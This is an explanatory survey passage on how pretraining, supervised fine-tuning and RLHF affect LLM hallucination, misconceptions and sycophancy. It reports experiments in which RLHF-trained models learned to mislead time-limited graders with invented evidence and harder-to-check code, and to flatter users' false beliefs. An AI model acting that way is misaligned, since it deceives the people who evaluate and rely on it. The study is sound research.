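A further experiment points more directly to misconceptions. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. On these versions, larger models were more truthful in every model family. The form of the questions therefore did not mislead the larger models, although they concede that a subtler weakness related to meaning could still play a part. Lin and colleagues concluded that scale alone would help less than fine-tuning models towards a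 goal other than imitating web text.

This kind of error also lies outside the theorem on arbitrary facts, which assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues classify it as "garbage in, garbage out", and their argument implies no minimum rate for it.

### What each stage of training contributed

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested that suggestion with InstructGPT, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

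During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept training the model on some of the original pretraining text, because otherwise it got worse at other tasks. This version is called InstructGPT, but they also tested one trained without the extra text. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models did on TruthfulQA when the prompt included a few ordinary trivia questions with answers. Models trained for the purpose scored the responses.

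| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| After RLHF, without pretraining text | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| After RLHF, with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about a third of the false answers, but mostly replaced them with uninformative ones. The share of answers that told the user something true rose by only 2 percentage points. The preference stage raised it by another 42 points and left hardly any uninformative answers.

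OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the new models, gives a second set of results that combines three model sizes. The TruthfulQA scores are 22% for GPT-3, 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 41% for InstructGPT. This increase is smaller than the one in the table and closer to the "about twice as often" in the paper's summary, but again all of it came from the training that followed supervised fine-tuning.

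Larger models also gained more from preference training. With the same trivia prompt, GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters gave true and informative answers to 19%, 19% and 25% of the questions. InstructGPT models of the same sizes did so for 29%, 46% and 69%. A plausible reason is that larger models have learned more myths and more of their corrections. A model trained only to imitate text tends to give whichever is more likely in the context, but preference training can teach it to give the correction.

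The smallest model improved the least. Most of its improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and human raters placed it slightly below the GPT-3 model of the same size. But it reached 52% when trained without the extra pretraining text. The myths came from the pretraining text, so training on it again may have restored some of them. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the added text also changed other things about the training.

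### Invention went the other way

Ouyang and colleagues also measured hallucination in tasks where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, such as summarising an article. Contractors marked whether each answer contained made-up information, and they found some in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

According to OpenAI's announcement, 41% of GPT-3's answers contained inventions, compared with 8% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after the preference training that produced InstructGPT. The 17% figure is lower than the paper's 21%, but both are more than twice the rate after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training therefore raised the rate of invention, which a comparison of only GPT-3 and InstructGPT would hide.

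The inventions may have survived training because graders gave such errors little weight, rather than because they failed to notice them. Noticing an invention requires a careful comparison with the source, whereas the claim that a broken mirror brings bad luck stands out immediately. But contractors from the same team found the inventions when the evaluation form asked about them. In training, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims, and in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A fuller summary with one unsupported detail could therefore win a comparison in training and still count as a hallucination in the evaluation. In the terms used earlier, the bonus b for a helpful answer can exceed the average penalty d even when graders catch the error fairly often.

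Length may also matter. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised fine-tuned model scored well partly because it wrote very short or broken answers. If its summaries were also shorter, it had fewer chances to invent anything. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

### Why misconceptions yield to this training

A widespread myth usually has a well-documented correction. Lin and colleagues attached a source, such as a Wikipedia page, to every question, and the person who took the test needed about two minutes per question. At that pace, all 817 questions would take one person about 27 hours. A grader could not, with similar effort, find out where thousands of obscure chemists studied, because much of that information is hard to find or was never published.

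Graders therefore often catch these errors, but some miss them because they share the misconception. Pairs of contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed about which answer was better 73% of the time, and for most comparisons only one contractor gave a judgement. If such disagreement is random, it mostly slows learning.

The base model's training data usually also contains the correction, because a myth common enough to appear in a test has been refuted in encyclopaedia entries, newspaper columns and school lessons. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a correct answer that the model has already learned. OpenAI describes InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and notes that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the computation for the largest InstructGPT model at 60 petaflop/s-days,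 against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. So little training on customers' prompts seems unlikely to have taught the model the facts behind hundreds of unrelated myths. The model probably had the facts already, and training changed which answer it gave.

One change in behaviour can correct many myths at once. Web text includes writing by astrologers and conspiracy theorists as well as doctors, and a base model can continue any of it. If training makes the model answer like a careful reference work, it should repeat fewer myths about coughs, mirrors and marriage law alike. The InstructGPT results fit this idea. Only about 12% of the prompts for the reward model were open questions of the kind in TruthfulQA, so the contractors can't have corrected each myth separately.

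Asking GPT-3, a base model, to be careful did not have the same effect as preference training. Lin and colleagues found that different prompts changed how often it was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. A cautious prompt made it say fewer false things but not supply more corrections.

Preference-based training did not teach InstructGPT to reject every false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that "some experts believe" it helps the brain to leave its altered state, then added that there was no hard scientific evidence. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it accepted the premise because few training prompts contained false premises. The sock question also isn't based on a popular myth, so the model was probably never trained on a correction.

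Misconceptions that don't meet these conditions will probably be harder to remove. A belief that specialists overturned only recently may appear in far more training documents than its correction does, and general graders may still hold it. The same applies to false claims in technical fields. Kalai and colleagues cite *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) as evidence that models replicate errors in their training data. An ordinary contractor is unlikely to recognise a false medical claim planted in that data.

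### Could the gain come from the test itself?

Since "No comment" counts as true, a model can improve its truth score by becoming evasive. Supervised fine-tuning made the model much more evasive, as the middle column of the table shows. InstructGPT did not become evasive, at least with the trivia prompt, where only 2.3% of its answers were true but uninformative.

The result changes with the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the test with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The RLHF model without pretraining text was then truthful on 94% of the questions, the same as the human participant. But more than a third of its answers were true but uninformative, and the share that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 59%. InstructGPT got worse on both truthfulness and the combined measure, and gave false answers to 39% of the questions instead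 of 29%. It beat GPT-3 by only 32% to 24% on true and informative answers. "Twice as often" is a fair summary of the average, but the advantage ranged from slight to nearly threefold depending on the conditions.

The informativeness score also fails to penalize some hedging, because it requires only that an answer be potentially relevant. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed several factors, and offered possible outcomes from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. That answer is relevant and makes no false claim. Ouyang and colleagues think the model hedges like this partly because they instructed contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. An answer that hedges a correction unnecessarily could score as well on TruthfulQA as one that states it plainly.

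The way the questions were selected also favors InstructGPT over GPT-3. More than half of them are in the test because the largest GPT-3 model failed to answer them reliably, and a model that differed from it at random would do better on some of these. Ouyang and colleagues report that their models were still significantly more truthful and informative on the other 380 questions, which nobody had tried on GPT-3. The improvement was only a couple of percentage points smaller than on the full test, so selection explains little of the gain.

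The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021. This does little to weaken the comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, because both started from the same pretraining, and any test questions in that text would have helped both. It is a serious problem for newer models, which may have been trained on the test and many discussions of it. A high score then shows that a model can answer these 817 questions, but is weaker evidence about how it handles other myths. Rewording the questions would catch a model that had memorised their exact text, but researchers would need questions about new misconceptions to catch one that had learned only the listed corrections.

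Disputed reference answers make small differences between good models hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer on 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7%. They also marked 6% of the human participant's answers as false. They suspect that some of these disagreements arose because the outsiders rushed and made mistakes. Even if the outsiders made no mistakes, 7% is far too little to explain the 42 points that preference training added. But when two models both score above 90%, the difference may only reflect whose answers better match the test writers' opinions.

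### Does the result hold for RLAIF, DPO and current models?

In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues claim more broadly that RLHF, RLAIF and DPO have all been shown to reduce hallucinations, "including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions". They cite one paper for each method.

The InstructGPT paper measures misconceptions and separates the results of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning. But its TruthfulQA scores combine conspiracy theories with 37 other categories, so they don't show how much the training reduced repetition of conspiracy theories.

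*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, the 2022 Anthropic paper cited for RLAIF, targets harmlessness, which only partly overlaps with truth. An AI grader looking for harm would have good reason to reject the claim that the US government caused 9/11, one of GPT-3's answers on TruthfulQA, but little reason to reject the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

Rafailov and colleagues mention misconceptions in the DPO paper to explain what preference training is for, without giving an error rate. DPO and RLHF share an optimum, so DPO should reduce misconceptions about as well as RLHF does, but TruthfulQA scores from before and after DPO would be better evidence.

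Later in the paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute the decrease to post-training in general, citing InstructGPT again, the GPT-4 technical report, and a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first two are OpenAI's reports on its own models. The third measures what people believe after talking to an AI system. A model that talked people out of conspiracy theories presumably did not endorse them in those conversations, but the study does not show whether it would have done so before post-training. The claim is well supported for RLHF and one generation of models, and plausible for the other methods.

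Shapira and colleagues (2026) found that public reward models often preferred agreement once the user had stated a mistaken belief, which suggests that the reward for correcting a misconception still depends on how the user asks. A model trained on such rewards might correct a myth when a user asks a neutral question but endorse it when the user already believes it. The standard form of TruthfulQA asks only neutral questions, so it doesn't test for this difference.

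The most popular benchmarks provide little evidence of whether models are repeating fewer myths. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, covering subjects such as advanced science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. TruthfulQA was not among them. Even top scores on all ten would not show whether a model still repeats, for example, the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

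## Can training on example answers teach a model to invent facts?

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning sometimes contain facts that were not in the model's earlier training data. In experiments, models that memorised many such facts then gave more false answers to other questions, including questions they had previously answered correctly. Stopping the training early prevented most of these additional errors. Training on example answers that matched what the model had already learned reduced its errors, but often also reduced the number of correct answers.

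### Why a correct answer can be a bad example

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that training on example answers can teach a model to invent facts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared two training examples. The first gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. If the pretraining text covered this, the model learns to answer with a fact from that text. The second gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pretraining text didn't cover that film, the model has nothing to connect the answer to. Even though the answer is true, the example then teaches the model to produce a plausible title without having learned the real one.

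A model can also learn to withhold what it knows, if the example answer says "I don't know" when the model does know. Writers can't reliably avoid this mistake, or the opposite one of stating facts the model doesn't know, because they can't see what the model knows, and an answer that suits one model may be wrong for another. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates a larger one's answers.

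Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so nobody has to know in advance which facts the model has learned. A wrong guess loses reward if the grader recognises the error. Schulman therefore proposed using example answers to teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. A writer draws on information h that the model cannot observe. A model that imitates the writer perfectly produces answer x with probability

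P(x) = Σ_h P(x|h) P(h).

Gao points out that this amounts to picking some h at random from one's prior beliefs and then writing as if one had observed it. Suppose a model gives each of five universities a 20% chance of being the one where a chemist studied. Writers who knew the answer would have named it without hedging. A model that imitates them perfectly also names one of the five without hedging, and is wrong four times in five. In theory, the problem disappears if the prompt contains everything relevant that the writer knows.

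### What happened when a model memorised new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of new facts in the training examples while keeping the number of examples fixed. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions built from the database Wikidata, such as where a person was born.

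The researchers first had to find out which questions the model could already answer correctly. They asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four questions of the same kind with their answers. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all.

| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
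|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, but some samples right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

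Each training set had 6,142 examples, and the share that were Unknown ranged from none to all. No subject or answer in the training examples appeared in the test, so a model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. Because these models did not abstain, any fall in correct answers meant an equal rise in wrong ones. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly, which slightly overstated the errors. When they checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong and the rest were paraphrases or gave a different level of detail.

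The models learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Errors on new questions fell during the first five to ten passes through the training set. By then a model could reproduce most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Errors rose again as it memorised the Unknown facts. After 50 passes every model had memorised its whole training set. By then test accuracy had dropped from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% when half the examples were Unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were. In the all-Unknown case, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

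A smaller training set of known facts could have caused part of this, so the researchers also deleted the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, which means the new facts had done no harm by then. After 50 passes, the models trained without Unknown examples had lost very little accuracy, and their lead over the models trained on the full set grew with the share of Unknown examples in that set. Early stopping works because the model has hardly begun to learn the new facts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them.

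A simple formula summarises the results. If k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and u the share that consists of Unknown facts it has learned to reproduce, then

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u (in percentage points).

The regression accounts for 86% of the variation. It predicts that memorising a training set in which half the facts are Unknown will lower accuracy by about 4 points, close to the observed fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. The harm also extended to seven kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, memorising the locations of obscure places made the model worse at saying who founded a company. The coefficients for these seven kinds of question were +3.2 and −3.0.

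Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give answers its own knowledge didn't support. That would fit Schulman's argument, but their main experiment can't confirm it. All the models answered every question, even those trained only on known facts, so they had no willingness to abstain that training could have reduced. The models may instead have forgotten old facts while storing thousands of new ones in the same parameters. The researchers acknowledge this and count both cases as hallucinations. Another possibility comes from a finding by Sun and colleagues, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). After a model learns a new fact, the words of that fact's answer become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

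### What a model says when it does not know

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether example answers can teach a model to invent facts. They kept the questions the same and changed the answers paired with the questions that were unfamiliar to the base model, Llama 2 7B.

Their hypothesis is that a model cannot link an unfamiliar question to its answer, so it reduces its training loss by learning a single blind guess for all such questions. The best guess is

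P_unf = arg min_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the answer given in an example and L is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is just the mix of answers found in the unfamiliar examples. Faced with an unfamiliar question later, the model should fall back on that mix.

An experiment with the multiple-choice exam MMLU used two training sets, each for a separate model. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the unfamiliar questions had only B and C as correct answers, in equal numbers. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

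The researchers then trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured familiarity by sampling 12 answers per question from the base model and counting the wrong ones.

- One model saw the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Another saw "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions and correct answers on the rest. It answered most familiar questions correctly and increasingly said "I don't know" on unfamiliar ones.
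- The last saw equally many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions. It said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

This is much better evidence for Schulman's argument than a fall in accuracy. The last two training sets had the same number of "I don't know" examples and differed only in how well those examples matched the model's knowledge. Without that match, the model withheld some answers it knew and still guessed at others. Kang and colleagues found that models also tend towards a default answer in reinforcement learning, where the rewards determine whether the default is a guess or an abstention.

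Reward models have this problem too. Training a reward model on unfamiliar biographies with high scores teaches it to give high scores to claims it cannot assess. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, a stronger model, and another on answers from Llama 2 7B itself. Llama's answers on unfamiliar subjects contained mostly errors, so they had low scores. In both cases the scores came from FActScore, which splits an answer into single claims and checks them against retrieved text.

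The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers badly overrated unfamiliar material, which affected the assistants trained with it. In biographies, the share of true claims was 47% after supervised fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with that reward model, and 64% with the one trained on Llama's own answers. For plots of films and books, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The best assistant wrote less detailed answers on unfamiliar subjects. FActScore produced both the training scores and these percentages, so an error the software consistently fails to detect would be missing from both.

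### Fitting the examples to the model

If the problem comes from a mismatch between the examples and what the model knows, a developer can measure the model's knowledge and adjust the examples. The developer can delete facts the model doesn't know, but also deleting those it recalls unreliably can lower accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training only on HighlyKnown facts gave 40.5% accuracy, while training only on MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalled unreliably, gave 43.6%. Training on MaybeKnown facts taught the model to recall such facts more often.

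Another way is to keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the base model answer each training question once and marked the ones it got wrong as uncertain. In one version of their method, they then replaced the correct answer to every uncertain question with an expression of ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on their Unknown examples. The table restates both results as shares of all test questions. The R-Tuning rows come from LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions.

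| Test | Training answers | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata questions, half of training set Unknown | All factual | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| | "I don't know" where Unknown | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| ParaRel, same subject areas as in training | All factual | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| | Ignorance where uncertain | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | All factual | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
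| | Ignorance where uncertain | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |

The replacement cut wrong answers by 61% on the Wikidata questions and by more than 80% on ParaRel. It also protected the PaLM model from the effects of long training, since the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed at 61.8% after 50 passes. But the ParaRel model's rate of correct answers on familiar subject areas fell by 28 points. A likely reason is that testing knowledge with one attempt is crude. In the Wikidata sample, 40% of questions were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown, so the model would often fail a single attempt even when it partly knew the fact. Labelling such a question "I don't know" trains the model to withhold what it knows, which is the mistake Schulman described.

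The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Zhang and colleagues scored it by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On familiar areas of ParaRel, it scored barely higher than ordinary fine-tuning (94.4 against 94.0 for LLaMA-13B). On new areas, it scored much higher than ordinary fine-tuning with the 13B model (77.3 against 64.1) but slightly lower with the 7B model (74.6 against 78.1).

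R-Tuning had a much larger effect on questions without an answer, such as how long an invented animal called the Leogoteo lives. LLaMA-13B refused 5% of these before any fine-tuning, 2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98% after R-Tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning had mixed effects on questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. It lowered the refusal rate of the 13B model from 24% to 6%, as we would expect from Schulman's argument, but raised that of the 7B model from 9% to 18%.

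Training a model to answer "I don't know" works poorly for biographies, because the model usually knows something about the person. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on their own answers, which contain few facts that are new to them. In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, they compared training on the model's own biographies with training on biographies it wrote when it could look things up. The looked-up biographies were more accurate (55.4% of claims were true, against 39.1%), but the model trained on them was slightly less accurate than the one trained on its own biographies (35.7% against 37.9%).

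The difference grew in the preference stage. DPO with looked-up biographies as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones lowered the share of true claims to 23.5% and raised the number of false claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by FActScore, raised the share of true claims to 41.6%. The model can copy the unfamiliar detail of the looked-up biographies, but it can't look anything up. So even a grader that usually picks the more accurate answer can increase hallucination if the model could not have written that answer from its own knowledge.

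In their main experiment, Lin, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions that came with human-written answers. They kept the human answers for instructions such as "tell me a story" but used the model's own answers where the instruction called for facts. The resulting model made 19.5 false claims per biography, compared with 26.8 after training on human answers only, and the share of claims that were true rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. True claims also fell, from 21.1 to 19.9 per biography, so part of the drop in false claims came from the model saying less. The share of true claims rose by less than 3 percentage points on a second set of factual instructions and did not rise on a third.

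The benefit in biographies lasted through later training. After the same kind of preference training for helpfulness, the model that began with human answers made 35.0 false claims per biography, and the one that began with the mixed answers made 28.7. Adding preferences for factual accuracy to the second model's training lowered this only to 28.5, so nearly all of the improvement on biographies came from the choice of example answers. Another language model, acting as judge, chose the final FLAME model over the conventionally trained one 51.2% of the time, so FLAME had not become less helpful.

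### When example answers reduce errors

Ordinary example answers can also reduce invention. In the training of InstructGPT, they greatly reduced it on tasks where the model had to work from a supplied text. On Gao's analysis, these tasks are different because the source text is in the prompt. A careful writer therefore uses no fact that the model cannot see, and the model learns to stay with the source by imitating the writer.

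Training on example answers can also help a model answer questions from memory. In the R-Tuning experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on all the correct answers, including those LLaMA-13B had got wrong, raised its accuracy on ParaRel from 41.5% to 66.5%, and on new subject areas from 34.5% to 41.8%. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, because the scoring looked for the correct answer in the first few words and a base model may ramble. But the model made only one pass through the examples, which is usually closer to real fine-tuning than the 50 passes after which the PaLM model did so badly.

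Teaching a model new facts can also do only modest damage to what it already knows. When Gekhman and colleagues trained on their categories in natural proportions, with 36% of the examples Unknown, 50 passes lowered test accuracy only from 43.5% to 41.8%. When half the examples were Unknown, the model memorised about 3,070 new facts and lost roughly 440 correct answers on a test of 10,481 questions. A company that needs its assistant to know those facts might accept this loss, although the test covers only a sample of what the model could have lost. The model also only had to reproduce each fact when asked the training question in its exact wording, which is a low standard for having learned it. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes new knowledge after pretraining as hard both to learn and to use.

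Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta aligned the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pretraining. This is a sensible precaution, but it is uncertain how much it helps in a large commercial assistant. The PaLM experiment used one model and short questions, and deliberately left out the other tasks that fill an assistant's training set, such as writing code or rephrasing a letter. Those tasks could dilute the effect of a few thousand unfamiliar facts. They could also add many more such facts, which developers would struggle to filter out because checking whether a model knows everything in a long answer takes far more work than testing it 170 times on a one-line question.

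## What happens to errors the grader cannot observe?

Training cannot directly remove an error that the grader overlooks. The error may remain as common as before. It becomes more common if the answers that contain it also tend to have features graders like, such as a confident tone. Or it may stay equally common but become harder to notice, because training has improved the argument around it. Counting false statements would not reveal this last change, and graders asked for their opinion would mistake it for progress.

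Researchers have found signs of all these outcomes, but the evidence is uneven. The main experiment with human graders had serious faults in its training setup. A large study found that invented citations became far more common after pretraining, but most of the increase appeared at supervised fine-tuning, which involves no grader.

### What graders reward when they cannot check

A grader comparing two short biographies of an obscure chemist can't tell which one names the right university without looking it up. They still have to choose, so they go by how confident each answer sounds, how long and detailed it is, whether it lists sources, and whether it agrees with the user.

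*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) presents the hypothesis that people more readily believe a claim stated confidently as fact. Complex language might also lead them to think that the writer is knowledgeable and the content therefore true. If so, a confident tone makes graders less likely to notice an error. In the earlier calculation, it would lower the detection rate d as well as raise the style bonus b.

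*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, verbose or sycophantic. It also describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model on a reward derived from users' votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The model learned to write long answers of lower quality.

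When people write, detail is a reasonable sign of knowledge, since someone who doesn't know where a chemist studied will usually leave it out. A language model can name a university whether or not it has learned the right one, so the more training rewards detail, the less a grader can infer from it. Longer answers also have room for more false claims, which may explain much of the rise in false claims per biography after preference training for helpfulness in the FLAME experiments.

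### When graders reward agreement

Human preferences appear to encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from Anthropic. Graders were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising a model against reward models sometimes led it to agree with the user at the expense of truth.

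A hired grader may reward agreement with a user's false belief without sharing it, because agreement can seem more polite or more helpful than a correction. But a user who rates their own conversation does hold the belief, so the correction looks wrong to them. Suppose 70% of graders share a misconception and each prefers the answer they believe. Training then makes the error more common, because most graders penalise the correct answer. By the formula for comparisons given earlier, a misconception that starts in half of the model's answers rises to 70% when β is 1 and to nearly 99% when β is 0.2. One that starts in a tenth of the answers rises to about 88% when β is 0.2.

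OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that such changes come from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. They also caution that most of the evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is observational. For example, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* mentions a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training made them sycophantic.

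The mathematics also indicates which questions are most at risk. If a share p of the starting model's answers endorse the user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes this share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the endorsing and the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Suppose m₁ is twice m₀. If the model starts out endorsing the mistake half the time, training raises this to 67%. If it starts at 2%, training raises it only to 4%. A fact that the model gives reliably whatever the user believes is therefore fairly safe, while one on which it wavers is not. Wavering is likely on obscure facts, which graders also find hardest to check.

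Training can increase sycophancy even when the reward model usually scores corrections higher. Because the formula averages exponentials of the rewards, a few very highly rewarded answers that endorse the user's mistake can outweigh many corrections when training is strong. A developer who compares only average rewards would miss this.

If well-informed graders consistently prefer corrections, the learned reward will favour corrections too, because it reflects their choices. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that no amount of preference data can solve the problem of sycophancy. Its argument is that a comparison between two answers doesn't record whether the winner was better or merely more agreeable. Shapira and colleagues instead propose a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before training, while otherwise changing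 the RLHF result as little as possible. However, someone has to identify which beliefs are wrong, or the penalty will also apply to agreement with users who are right.

### Graders with only a few minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to notice. They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare what graders approved with what was correct.

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Graders could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset, and graders had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all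 the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

The researchers used three rewards for training:

- For the reading task, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.
- A general reward model, also for the reading task, learned from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. Graders in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward predicted a grader's verdict almost as well as another grader's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63 between graders).

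The 35 graders for the reading task were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students by their own account. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. All graders earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
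| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that graders accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. After training with the task-specific reward, graders were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase.

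Changes in the answers help explain this. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions before RLHF were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, it supported the wrong answer to a question about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the grader cited them as a reason to agree. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the mistake.

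The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. Those programs often passed every test that a grader wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. The grader's own tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

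The graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the increase in errors. Between 71% and 90% of graders made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting, which means the result was not due to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose much less. The reading model's arguments were often unconvincing, because it was not rewarded for convincing ones, and graders tended to say they were unsure. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

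A hallucination rate alone would not show the change. According to a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accuracy with the general reward fell from about 52% to about 50%, so wrong answers rose only from about 48 to 50 per 100. If the acceptance rates in the table apply to all wrong answers, the number that graders accepted rose from about 22 to 35 per 100 answers.

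### Problems with the training set-up

Chandna and colleagues tried to build on this experiment, but their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This led them to examine the code, where they found that the reward models had scored answers about the passages without being given the passages. The reward models could assess how persuasive an argument sounded but could not check it.

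The model being trained rarely had enough information either. The code cut the model's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that roughly 86–88% did not contain enough information to settle the question. Training can teach a model without that information to argue well, but not to be right more often.

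They then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. The longer inputs required a newer model, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

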